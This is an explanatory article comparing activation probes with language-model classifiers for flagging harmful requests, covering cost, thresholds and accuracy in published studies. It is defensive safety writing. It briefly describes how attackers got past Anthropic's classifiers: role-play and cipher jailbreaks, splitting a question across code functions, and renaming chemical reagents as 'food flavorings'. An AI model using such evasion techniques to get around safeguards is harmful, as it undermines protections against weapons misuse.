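# Activation probes and language-model classifiers for detecting harmful requests: cost and accuracy in production

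## What are activation probes and language-model classifiers?

Activation probes and language-model classifiers are two ways to detect harmful requests to a large language model, such as requests for help making a chemical weapon or breaking into a computer network. A language-model classifier is a second language model that processes the conversation and classifies it as harmful or not. An activation probe is a much smaller classifier, often a single weighted sum, that uses numbers the first model has already computed while processing the same text. Both methods produce a score or a verdict. When the result indicates harm, the company running the service can refuse the request, cut the answer off partway, or send the conversation for a closer check.

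### Why providers add classifiers

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but this training often fails against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around it by, for example, hiding the request in a role-play or a cipher. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with jailbreaks aimed at ten questions about chemical weapons. The model refused 14% of the attempts with refusal training alone, and the system blocked over 95% after the researchers added classifiers. They used only prompts that had drawn a harmful answer from a model without refusal training, so the 14% doesn't measure how often the model refuses blunt requests. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind also call current training techniques too fragile to rely on, and turn to monitoring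 the deployed model instead.

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are named after a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about permitted and forbidden content. Language models used the rules to generate training examples in many languages and jailbreak styles. Anthropic trained two classifiers from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, one for requests and one for answers. The classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to serve the main model and raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 from Claude.ai. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* lists both figures as drawbacks of this first generation. An earlier prototype, tuned mainly for robustness, refused about 44% of traffic.

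Sharma and colleagues estimated the compute figure by sampling 1,000 real exchanges, measuring the amount of text in each, and applying Anthropic's public prices for the models involved. The average input was about 30 times as long as the average answer, so nearly all of the extra cost came from processing the input a second time. Activation probes avoid this by reusing the computation from the main model's first pass.

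### Tokens, layers and activations

Before a language model processes text, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It assigns each token a vector, which is a list of numbers, often several thousand long. The model has a stack of layers, and each layer computes a new vector for every token from that token's old vector and the vectors of the tokens before it. These vectors are the model's activations. The model uses the last layer's output to compute probabilities for the next token, and the serving software ordinarily discards the activations after use. A probe reads the activations of the host model, which is the deployed model that answers the user.

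Because each vector depends on the tokens before it, a word's activations also reflect its context. The word "flavoring" produces one vector in a cake recipe and a different one in a conversation where the user has defined it as a code word for a chemical.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced probes as a way to study image-recognition networks. They trained a simple classifier on the output of each layer without changing the network. In one network, ResNet-50, the probes' error rate fell from 99% on the raw image to 31% at the deepest layer in their table. The deeper layers rearrange information already in the pixels so that a weighted sum can pick it out. Similarly, a probe for harmful requests depends on the host model's ordinary processing of text to separate harmful from harmless content well enough for a very simple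 classifier to find the boundary.

### The linear probe

Let x be the activation vector of one token at one layer. A linear probe has a weight for every number in x, which together make up the vector w, and one constant b. It computes

z = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

and passes the result through the sigmoid function,

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ),

which turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A z of 0 gives 0.5, and a z of 3 gives about 0.95.

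To train the probe, a developer collects texts labelled "harmful" or "harmless", runs them through the host model and stores the activations. An optimisation procedure then adjusts w and b to reduce the cross-entropy loss. This loss is −ln σ(z) for a harmful example and −ln(1 − σ(z)) for a harmless one, so a confident mistake increases the loss far more than an uncertain one. The host model stays frozen, so a developer can add, retrain or remove a probe without changing the host model's answers.

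The training data can be synthetic. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) used about 70,000 prompts written by language models, half of them requests for information about biological weapons. The developer also has to choose which layer the probe reads. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared several layers of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on held-out data and chose layer 31 of 80. The developer can also join the vectors from several layers into one long x, which leaves the formula unchanged.

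### From token scores to one score

The formula gives a score for each token, while the provider needs a decision about a whole text. The simplest remedy is to take the mean over all n tokens:

mean score = (1/n) · [(w·x₁ + b) + (w·x₂ + b) + … + (w·xₙ + b)]

with the sigmoid applied afterwards. This works poorly on long inputs. Suppose that 20 tokens of a 2,000-token prompt carry a harmful request and have a z of 5, while the other 1,980 have a z of −2. The mean is −1.93, and the prompt passes as harmless. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues attribute the weakness of mean probes on long inputs to this kind of dilution.

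Taking the highest token score instead would solve the dilution but create the opposite problem, since one token with a freakishly high score could condemn an entire conversation. An exponential moving average (EMA) lies between the two. It keeps a running score E that mixes each new token's score s with the previous running score, and the final score is the highest value that E reaches:

sₜ = σ(w·xₜ + b)

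E₀ = 0, and Eₜ = α·sₜ + (1 − α)·Eₜ₋₁

EMA score = max(E₁, E₂, …, Eₙ)

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues set α to 0.5. After a run of zeros, one token that scores 1 raises E to 0.5, a second in a row raises it to 0.75 and a third to 0.875. Each token that scores 0 then halves E. If the provider flags anything above 0.8, three high-scoring tokens in a row are enough, however long the surrounding text. The probe needs to store only one number between tokens, so it can update its score while the host model is still writing. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, chose this method over a sliding-window average at deployment for that reason.

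A probe can also learn how much weight to give each token. In an attention-weighted average, the probe uses one learned vector to score each token's relevance and another to score its harmfulness. It converts the relevance scores into positive weights that add up to 1, then uses those weights to average the harm scores into a final score. This makes the probe more flexible, but it can give too much weight to the wrong tokens. In one prompt that McKenzie and colleagues examined, the word "jammer" received a high harm score, but most of the weight fell on the innocuous words "research" and "purposes", and the probe did not flag the prompt. Kramár and colleagues found that this kind of probe also raised too many false alarms on long inputs, and they designed newer probes to avoid this.

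### Prompted and fine-tuned classifiers

A language-model classifier takes the text itself as input. The quickest way to build one is to prompt an existing model. The developer writes an instruction describing the forbidden content, adds the conversation, and reads the model's reply. Kramár and colleagues prompted Gemini models this way to get a plain verdict. McKenzie and colleagues wanted a graded score, so they compared the probabilities the model assigned to two continuations, one calling the text high-stakes and the other low-stakes. A prompted classifier needs no training data, and the developer can change the policy just by changing the instruction.

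The alternative is fine-tuning, or training a language model further on labelled examples of the task. An early example is Llama Guard, which Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) built at Meta from the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They trained it on three quarters of a dataset of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. The model receives a list of forbidden categories along with the conversation and answers "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that first token is the score. Because the categories are part of the input, a user can change the list without retraining, so Llama Guard keeps some of the flexibility of a prompted classifier.

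Fine-tuning lets a smaller model work as a classifier. In Anthropic's tests, classifiers fine-tuned from Haiku blocked more jailbreaks than the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet did under any of three prompting methods, while refusing fewer ordinary conversations and using less compute. When Sharma and colleagues left out the training data generated from the rules about *harmless* content, robustness dropped by over 40%, presumably because the classifier had fewer examples of where the boundary lay.

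Some fine-tuned classifiers end with the same calculation as a linear probe. McKenzie and colleagues, for instance, replaced the last layer of a language model with a linear classifier, then trained the whole network for the new task. That network has to process every conversation from the beginning. A probe uses a network that someone else trained for another purpose and that is running anyway, so it adds only the final calculation. McKenzie and colleagues estimated that this reduces the computation needed about a millionfold.

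### Requests, answers and exchanges

Classifiers also differ in which part of a conversation they judge. A request classifier can block a harmful prompt before the host model writes anything. An answer classifier judges the host model's output, and can stop an answer midway if it scores the text as it is generated. Inan and colleagues treat classifying requests and classifying answers as separate tasks, because users mostly ask for information and models mostly supply it. They switch between the tasks by changing the wording of the classifier's instruction.

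Anthropic's first system used one classifier for requests and another for answers, and attackers found ways around both. Some split a harmful question across the functions of a computer program and asked the host model to reassemble it, so the request classifier received the question only in fragments. Others told the host model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", which made the answer look harmless to the answer classifier because it had no access to the request.

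Cunningham, Wei and colleagues replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the request. It scores the request first, then keeps rescoring the exchange as the answer grows. Paid testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one, which is about half the rate. The new rate is uncertain because it is based on only two vulnerabilities. The two systems also guarded different host models, although the researchers doubt that this affected the comparison much. The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the old system because a Haiku-sized model now had to read the answers as well. A probe that runs while the host model writes can use both the request and the answer without this extra reading, since the activations for the answer already depend on the request.

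### Thresholds and error rates

A score becomes a decision through a threshold: the classifier flags every case that scores above it. Four measures describe the result.

- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful cases that it misses, or one minus the TPR.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that it flags.
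- The AUROC is the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Lowering the threshold raises both the TPR and the FPR, so a TPR means little without the corresponding FPR. Providers usually choose a tolerable FPR first. For example, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set the thresholds of several classifiers so that each flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT.

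The tolerable rate has to be very low because harmful requests are rare. Take a million requests of which 100 are harmful, and a classifier with a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 1%:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only about one flag in 200 is correct. If the provider refused every flagged request, it would turn away nearly 10,000 harmless ones to stop 50 harmful ones. For half of the flags to be correct at the same TPR, the FPR would have to fall to 0.005%.

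The rates in this example are close to real ones. At an FPR of 1%, the best probe tested by McKenzie and colleagues caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, and their best language-model classifier caught 55%. They counted any conversation that could lead to significant harm as high-stakes, including an innocent question about medical treatment, so such conversations are more common than malicious requests. Half the conversations in their test sets were high-stakes, so about 98% of the probe's flags would be correct. If only 100 conversations in a million were high-stakes, fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. McKenzie and colleagues therefore judged that neither the probes nor most of the language models were fit to act alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

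A classifier can have this problem despite a high AUROC. The same study reports a mean AUROC above 0.91 for its probes. AUROC covers every possible threshold, including those that would flag a third of all harmless traffic, so a classifier can score well while doing poorly at the strictest thresholds. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore scored their classifiers only at FPRs between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale that gives the lower rates more weight.

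A false flag does much less harm when it leads to a second check instead of a refusal. In the example above, the provider could send the 10,049 flagged requests to a slower and more accurate classifier. Users would notice at most a delay, and the slower classifier would process only about 1% of the traffic. The provider could also set a lower threshold at the first check, so that it flags more requests, because any harmful request it misses never reaches the second. Anthropic tried this on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger classifier, and the two together flagged 0.05%.

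## How much cheaper is a probe?

### Cost per token

Researchers usually compare the two methods in FLOPs. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication or an addition. To compute w·x, a linear probe multiplies each number in the activation vector by its weight and adds the product to a running total. That takes two FLOPs per number, so a probe on one layer of width d (a layer whose vectors hold d numbers) costs about 2d FLOPs per token. A probe on all L layers reads Ld numbers:

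probe cost per token ≈ 2Ld

The constant b, the sigmoid and the moving average add only a few operations. The software can add each layer's contribution to the total as soon as that layer has run, so it doesn't have to hold every layer's vector until the end.

A language model also consists mostly of weighted sums, but it has far more of them. Its parameters are the weights in those sums. For each token, the model multiplies nearly every parameter by some number and adds the result to a total, so a model with N parameters costs

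language-model cost per token ≈ 2N

In some models, N should count only the parameters used for each token. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists DeepSeek-V3 as having 671 billion parameters, of which the model uses 37 billion for any one token.

The 2N rule leaves out the work of relating each token to the tokens before it, which grows with the length of the text. McKenzie and colleagues include this work in their formula for Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion parameters. For a text of S tokens, the total is

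16,000,000,000 · S + 262,144 · S²

At 4,000 tokens, the upper limit in their datasets, the second term adds less than 7%, and they ignored it. The two terms become equal at about 61,000 tokens. For Gemma 3 12B, where five of every six layers attend to only a short window, the same calculation gives about 400,000 tokens. A linear probe doesn't have the second term, so its advantage grows on very long inputs. Kramár and colleagues show that a probe with an attention-weighted average also avoids this term, because the software keeps running totals as tokens arrive instead of going back over earlier ones.

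### The Gemma 3 example

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues illustrate the difference with two open models from Google. They take a linear probe that reads every layer of Gemma 3 27B, and compare it with running the smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier. With 46 layers of width 4,096, the costs per token are:

probe: 2 × 46 × 4,096 = 376,832 FLOPs

language model: 2 × 4 billion = 8 billion FLOPs

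The probe is therefore about 21,000 times cheaper. However, the layer count and width are wrong for this model. Ji (2025), in *Gemma explained*, an article on Google's developer blog, prints the structure of Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers of width 5,376. A configuration file quoted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, has the same two numbers. In Ji's printout, 4,096 is the size of an intermediate vector inside each layer. The 46 may come from the previous generation, since a configuration file for Gemma 2 27B on Hugging Face lists 46 layers. With the correct figures, the probe costs

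2 × 62 × 5,376 = 666,624 FLOPs

and the ratio falls to about 12,000.

The figure of 8 billion is also slightly high. Google DeepMind counts 3,209 million parameters in Gemma 3 4B, leaving out the image encoder and the embedding table. A classifier that reads text doesn't run the image encoder, and it only looks up one row of the embedding table for each token. The language model therefore uses 6.4 billion FLOPs per token, and the ratio is about 9,600. The corrections roughly halve the published ratio, but they don't affect the paper's conclusion that the probe itself uses a negligible amount of compute.

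By the same count, the host model, Gemma 3 27B, uses about 51 billion FLOPs per token. The 4B classifier adds about 13% to that, and the probe adds about 0.001%. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested several intermediate designs that retrain the host's last layers and run only those a second time. Rerunning one of Gemma's 62 layers would add about 1.6%.

### Why the published ratios differ

Published estimates put a probe at about ten thousand to about a million times cheaper than a language-model classifier. They compare different probes with different classifiers, and not all of them measure cost in FLOPs.

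| Source | Probe | Language-model classifier | Measure of cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham, Wei and colleagues | Linear, all layers of Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 4B | FLOPs per token | About 21,000 (9,600 to 12,000 when corrected) |
| McKenzie and colleagues | Attention-weighted, one layer of Llama-3.3-70B | Models with 8 to 12 billion parameters | FLOPs, including the classifier's instructions | About 1,000,000 |
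| Kramár and colleagues | Small neural network, one layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Price of API use, without reasoning tokens | Over 10,000 |

McKenzie and colleagues estimate that their probe, which reads one layer of width 8,192, uses 2 × 8,192 = 16,384 FLOPs per token. Llama-3.1-8B uses 16 billion, about 977,000 times as many. The same formulas give a ratio of about 120,000 for a classifier with one billion parameters and 8.5 million for one with 70 billion. The estimate for the probe may be half the true figure, because an attention-weighted probe computes two weighted sums per token and the formula appears to count only one. Counting both would reduce the ratio for Llama-3.1-8B to about 490,000.

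This estimate differs from the Gemma example mainly because the Gemma probe reads 62 layers instead of one. It therefore needs about 41 times as much compute, even though each layer is narrower. Llama-3.1-8B also needs about 2.5 times as much compute as the classifier in the Gemma example. Dividing 977,000 by both factors gives 9,600, the corrected Gemma ratio.

McKenzie and colleagues counted every token the classifier processed, including its instructions, but did not have it write out any reasoning. Both choices matter most for short requests. Suppose a user sends 100 tokens, the classifier's instructions take up 400, and the classifier writes 128 tokens of reasoning before its verdict. The classifier then processes 628 tokens and the probe processes 100, so the classifier-to-probe ratio for that request is about six times the ratio per token.

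Developers can also make a language-model classifier use less computation. McKenzie and colleagues assumed that Llama-3.3-70B would have to process the whole conversation again when it acted as its own monitor, because the classification prompt used a different format. They point out that a developer could keep the original format and put the question at the end, so the model could reuse its earlier computation and process only the question. They did not test how well this works.

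Kramár and colleagues measured the cost of language models by the price of using them through an API, the interface that software uses to send requests to a model. They left out the cost of "thinking" tokens, which make up the reasoning a model generates before its answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro often generated more than the minimum of 128 thinking tokens, so using it as a classifier cost more than they estimated.

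Kramár and colleagues' ratio can't be a plain count of FLOPs. The probe they selected first passes each activation vector through a neural network with two layers of 100 units. On a model as wide as Gemma 3 27B, this step would take about 1.1 million FLOPs per token, roughly 100 times as many as a linear probe on the same layer. Yet they describe the costs of their linear and more complex probes as almost identical. Prices also depend on what a company chooses to charge, so "over 10,000 times" should be read as a rough lower bound.

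### Training and very long inputs

All three ratios count only the compute used to run a classifier after training. They also assume that obtaining the activations takes no extra compute, which is true when the probe reads the host model. A company that had to run a second model just to obtain activations would have to add that model's full 2N to the probe's total.

McKenzie and colleagues needed two Nvidia H100 chips to compute the activations for training. Training a probe on the saved activations then took up to two hours on one older A100 chip, while fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B took about two hours on one H100. The millionfold saving therefore does not extend to training, where the two methods took similar amounts of time. Both were cheap. The team stored 414 gigabytes of data and activations for less than $10 a month, and spent about $7,000 on computing for the whole project, including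 failed experiments.

Very long inputs are much harder to train on because activations take up far more space than text. A token is usually a few characters long, but its activation vector from one layer of Gemma 3 27B takes about 11 kilobytes at two bytes per number. A million-token prompt would produce about 11 gigabytes of activations per layer, so the 80 gigabytes of memory on an H100 would hold seven such prompts.

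Kramár and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained a probe on inputs of up to a million tokens. With short inputs, they could keep the activations for the whole training set of 3,175 examples in the memory of Google's AI chips for all 1,000 training steps. The activations for the long inputs did not fit, even on large clusters, so the team had to move them in and out of memory in small batches. Training cost 22 times as much as it did on short inputs. The team also had to write its own data-loading software, with optimisations that made the chips about five times as productive.

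The 22-fold increase affects only training, so it doesn't make the finished probe more expensive to run. But developers rarely train a probe only once. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data. They also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to generate and test about 2,500 designs. A 22-fold increase would make that kind of search hard to justify, and they chose to design probes that could learn from short inputs and still work on long ones.

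Storage also grows with the number of layers. Saving all 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B would take about 670 kilobytes per token. Kramár and colleagues used one layer and recommend saving its activations to disk so that developers can try new probe designs without rerunning the host model. They note that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, whose probes read many layers, recommend generating the activations during training instead.

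### Labels, retraining and engineering

Probes and fine-tuned classifiers also need labelled examples, which add to their cost, while prompted classifiers do not. In the Gemini project, cybersecurity experts selected and labelled the short attack prompts and harmless requests that resembled attacks. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues labelled their probe's training data with a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model than the Haiku models they used as external classifiers. Labels from their usual synthetic data worked about as well, so they could have avoided this expense. The probe also needed only about a quarter of the training set, and more examples did not improve it.

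When the host model changes, the developer can reuse the labelled texts but has to compute new activations, retrain the probe and choose a new threshold. A probe's weights fit the activations of one model, and a new model may represent the same text with entirely different vectors. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran their main experiments with a probe on Claude Sonnet 4, then used one on Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the production system. A language-model classifier takes text as input, so it can keep working with a new host, although the provider would still want to test it on the new model's answers.

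Installing a probe also requires changing the software that serves the host model so that it passes activations to the probe while handling live traffic. Neither company has published what this cost. Kramár and colleagues thank 15 people for adding probes to Gemini, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues credit 14 with work on infrastructure for probes and classifiers, which gives a rough idea of the effort. These costs are mostly fixed, so they matter little to a company with billions of requests, but a small service may spend less by prompting a small language model than by paying engineers to install a probe.

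### When the ratio matters

Shrinking a probe that already uses very little compute has almost no effect on the total. Suppose a probe reads every layer of Gemma 3 27B and sends 5% of the traffic to Gemma 3 4B. Averaged over all traffic, the second model uses about 320 million FLOPs per token and the probe uses 0.67 million, or 0.2% of the total. Cutting the probe from 62 layers to one would save less than that 0.2%, while sending 4% of the traffic to the second model instead of 5% would save about 20%. A provider can therefore use a larger probe if it better chooses which cases to pass on. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues had their probe read every layer because this blocked more attacks than reading fewer layers and added almost no compute.

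By the same arithmetic, if the probe wrongly sends 1% of harmless traffic to the 4B model, the extra checks take nearly 100 times as much compute as running the probe. When a flag leads directly to a refusal, a false flag denies a user's harmless request, which a count of FLOPs doesn't measure. Kramár and colleagues allowed for this when they chose their thresholds, by giving false flags on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks.

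The compute savings for a whole system are much smaller than the ratios between a probe's compute and a language model's. The production system that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built used about 40 times less compute than their earlier exchange classifier, which processed all traffic. The language-model classifier accounted for nearly all of the remaining compute, even though it processed only the cases that the probe passed on. Part of the 40-fold saving came from a newer, better-optimised version of the classifier, which used about a third as much compute even without the probe. A provider that ran both methods on every request and combined their scores would save no compute, however little the probe used.

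## How accurate are probes on the same test data as language-model classifiers?

Several teams have tested probes and language-model classifiers on the same labelled texts. The best probes perform about as well as a small or medium-sized language-model classifier, and usually worse than the strongest large one. Probes do better than this in some published results, mostly because they were trained on examples from the same source as the test data and the language model was not.

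### Fine-tuned classifiers of several sizes

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared probes with fine-tuned classifiers. The host model, XL, was the largest in a family of Claude 3 Sonnet models. They fine-tuned four smaller members of the family (L, M, S and XS) as classifiers, and XL itself as an upper limit. All of them were trained on the same synthetic data about biological weapons and classified only the user's prompt.

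The team made about 4,000 of the harmful test cases by disguising a fixed set of dangerous biology questions, partly with methods absent from the training data. The other 2,500 were prompts that people had written while attacking Anthropic's earlier safeguards and that had drawn a harmful answer. The harmless cases included OR-Bench, a benchmark with many innocent prompts that look dangerous, so the same thresholds would flag a smaller share of harmless requests in ordinary traffic.

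Each classifier's score was the area under its TPR curve for FPRs from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale, averaged over three training runs.

| Classifier | Extra compute, as % of the host model's | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1* | Below XS |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1* | Between S and M |
| Suffix probe | 3 | Between S and M |
| Host with its last layer retrained | 4.25* | About level with L |
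| XS, fine-tuned | 0.6 | |
| S, fine-tuned | 2 | |
| M, fine-tuned | 9 | |
| L, fine-tuned | 25 | |

The figures with an asterisk are plausible values the team chose for illustration, because Anthropic keeps the design of its models confidential. The 0.1% for a linear probe is probably much too high, since the same calculation for Gemma 3 27B gives about 0.001%.

A separate language model would therefore have to use between 2% and 9% of the host model's compute to match the moving-average probe. The team is more cautious in its summary and rates the probe as equal to the classifier that uses 2%.

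The mean probe and the moving-average probe have the same weights, which the team trained on the mean activation vector of each prompt. The probes differ only in how they combine token scores at test time, yet one is less accurate than the smallest language-model classifier and the other is more accurate than the second smallest. A probe may therefore perform poorly because of how it combines scores, even when the activations contain the information it needs.

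### Suffix probes and retrained layers

The other two designs in the table use a little more compute to extract more information from the host model. A suffix probe adds a question to the end of the conversation, asking whether it contains harmful content, and reads the activations of the final token without requiring the host model to answer. That token's activations can combine the relevant information from the whole conversation. In Cunningham, Peng and colleagues' test, the suffix probe worked about as well as the moving average, which needs no extra tokens, so the 3% of extra compute brought no clear benefit.

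Two other teams had better results with suffixes, but they used a weaker baseline, a probe that reads only the last token of the original text. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI found that adding a question improved such a probe most when it had few training examples. Putting the question both before and after the text was only slightly better than putting it just after.

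David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, measured a gain from the suffix of up to about 0.04 in AUROC on data unlike the training set. The gain depended on asking the model to classify the input, but the labels could be meaningless. Suffixes on an unrelated topic, or with only an instruction to pay attention, helped little. This suggests that classifying the text matters more than a description of what counts as harmful. The suffix also helped probes that combine many tokens, although the best wording varied with the model and the type of probe.

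Adding a suffix takes little extra compute if the conversation keeps its original format, because the host model processes only the new tokens. Tillman and Mossing instead rewrote each conversation as plain text inside a new message, so the host model had to process all of it again. They could reuse that second pass for several questions, such as one about violence and another about harassment, but it would still roughly double the compute needed to read the conversation.

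Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also trained a copy of the host's final layer to complete the suffix with "harmful" or "not". The copy takes its input from the layer below, which the host has already run, and the original layer still produces the user's answer. The extra computation is one layer plus the suffix. This classifier was roughly as accurate as one that uses 25% as much computation as the host, and it came close to the fully fine-tuned XL.

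The researchers expected retraining more layers to help further, but when they tried 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers, they found no clear trend beyond the variation between runs. The partly retrained models had a much higher loss on data like the training set than fully fine-tuned models with the same test score, so a developer who chose by that loss alone would have wrongly rejected the partly retrained models. The researchers think that starting from a larger model helps a classifier cope with unfamiliar attacks, which a check on familiar data wouldn't reveal.

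### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues compared their probes with prompted and fine-tuned language models, from one billion to 70 billion parameters. They trained the probes and the fine-tuned models on about 8,000 synthetic texts and tested all three on six outside datasets, which included medical notes, posts about mental health and conversations in which a model uses software tools.

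The probe on Llama-3.3-70B had a higher mean AUROC than every one-billion-parameter model, the prompted Llama-3.1-8B, and both the prompted and fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B. The fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and the larger prompted models did better than the probe. The gap was wider at low false-positive rates, as in the detection rates of 43% and 55% given earlier for an FPR of 1%.

The study is useful for comparing the two methods because both judged whether the same texts were high-stakes, a broad and rather fuzzy concept. Its figures don't measure how well either method detects misuse, because many high-stakes conversations are innocent.

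The probes improved quickly when trained on examples from the setting where they would be used. The probe's AUROC was above 0.99 on synthetic test data but averaged 0.916 on the six outside datasets. McKenzie and colleagues then continued training the probe on a little labelled data from the outside datasets that had extra examples. It improved with 32 examples, half of them high-stakes, and with more it outperformed the prompted Llama-3.3-70B, the strongest language model in the comparison. Even with 256 real examples, training on synthetic data first and then on the real examples worked better than using either alone.

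The attention-weighted probe has only two vectors of 8,192 weights each to adjust, which may be why so few examples made a difference. A provider could label a few dozen conversations from its own service and retrain the probe on them with little compute. It could also retrain a language-model classifier on them, but McKenzie and colleagues did not test that.

### Attacks written by people

Of these tests, the one by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues is closest to a provider's actual problem. They used about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, excluding every attacker whose work had gone into training the classifiers. They compared a probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 with two fine-tuned classifiers, one based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model, and the other on an internal model about a third the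 size of Haiku 4.5. They set each threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat.

An attack counted as successful if the host model's answer was harmful and the classifier never flagged the exchange. The team used language models to judge the answers, with a marking scheme for each question. About 1.4% of attacks got past the probe. The probe did better than the smaller classifier and almost as well as the one built on Haiku 4.5, whose rates are shown only as bars in a chart. The test may slightly overstate the performance of all three, because it counted an attack as stopped even if the exchange was flagged after some harmful text had already appeared.

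This result is stronger than the earlier Claude 3 study's. The newer probe reads every layer instead of one, and the team changed its training to suit answers that arrive token by token. Both changes reduced the number of successful attacks. The two studies used different host models, attacks and comparison models, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the probe itself.

However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did, though the researchers do not say how many more. WildChat consists mostly of everyday conversations, and a classifier can refuse 0.1% of those while refusing a much larger share of questions from chemists or biologists. If the team had set the thresholds to give equal false positive rates on science questions, the probe would have needed a higher threshold and missed more attacks. "Almost as well as Haiku 4.5" therefore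 overstates the probe's performance for a service with many scientific users.

### Prompted models and open guard models

Tillman and Mossing compared probes on GPT-4o with prompting GPT-4o itself. Their data included 2,610 passages that experts had labelled by hand for several kinds of restricted content, and they reported results for harassment and violence. For the prompting method, they asked GPT-4o whether a passage contained the restricted content and compared how likely the model was to answer "Yes" or "No". Prompting worked well without any training data, but a plain probe on the last token did better when given enough labelled examples.

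They got a similar result from probes that read the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the activations as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given token. But they did not fine-tune a language model for the comparison, and they say that in their experience a much smaller moderation model, fine-tuned on a different and larger dataset, equals or slightly beats their best method. For a company that already has such a model, the result is a reason to consider probes for their lower cost, but not a reason to expect better accuracy.

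McKenzie and colleagues give two reasons why their probes needed real examples to beat a prompted model, while Tillman and Mossing's probes at OpenAI did not. First, Tillman and Mossing trained on the same kind of real data that they tested on. Second, Tillman and Mossing say they put little effort into their prompts, whereas McKenzie and colleagues tried four templates for each model and kept the one that worked best on development data. The choice of template made a large difference, especially for small models.

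McKenzie and colleagues also tested language-model classifiers that reason before giving a verdict. Reasoning raised the AUROC of Gemma 3 12B from 0.908 to 0.959 but lowered that of Llama-3.3-70B from 0.970 to 0.928. Two more advanced models, DeepSeek V3 and Claude Sonnet 4, reached about 0.96 with reasoning.

Several newer studies compare probes with guard models, which are fine-tuned classifiers like Llama Guard that anyone can download. They usually report F1, a single score based on precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall, which is another name for the TPR:

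F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a probe-based classifier called SIREN in *LLM Safety From Within*. They trained a linear probe on every layer with a penalty that pushed most of its weights towards zero, kept the activations whose weights remained large, and passed these to a small neural network. For a fair comparison, they built SIREN on the same general-purpose models that other developers had turned into guard models. The table shows the average F1 over seven public benchmarks, in percent.

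| Underlying model | SIREN | Guard model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 85.6 | 81.7 (Qwen3Guard) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 85.7 | 70.7 (Llama Guard 3) |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.7 | 83.4 (Qwen3Guard) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.3 | 77.0 (Llama Guard 3) |

SIREN scored higher in every row, but its lead was much smaller over Qwen3Guard, the newer of the two guard families. At both sizes, Qwen3Guard scored higher than SIREN on two of the seven benchmarks, ToxicChat and WildGuard.

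In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained a six-layer neural network on the last token's activations from Llama-3.1-8B. It scored 83.5% on AEGIS 2.0, a set of labelled conversations between people and language models, compared with 81.9% for the guard model WildGuard and 77.3% for Llama Guard 3. On another benchmark, BeaverTails, it scored 82.7%, behind several guards, the best of which scored 89.9%. The researchers took the guards' scores from other papers, so differences in setup may account for gaps of a point or two. Their probe scored 99.1% on WildJailbreak, but they used only the part of the dataset without jailbreaks. They conclude that harmful and harmless prompts are linearly separable inside the model, but a six-layer network can't establish that, because it can also separate classes that aren't linearly separable.

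How much a more complex probe gains over a linear one is a question that Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, studied directly. They kept the linear formula and added terms that multiply activations together:

z = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + …

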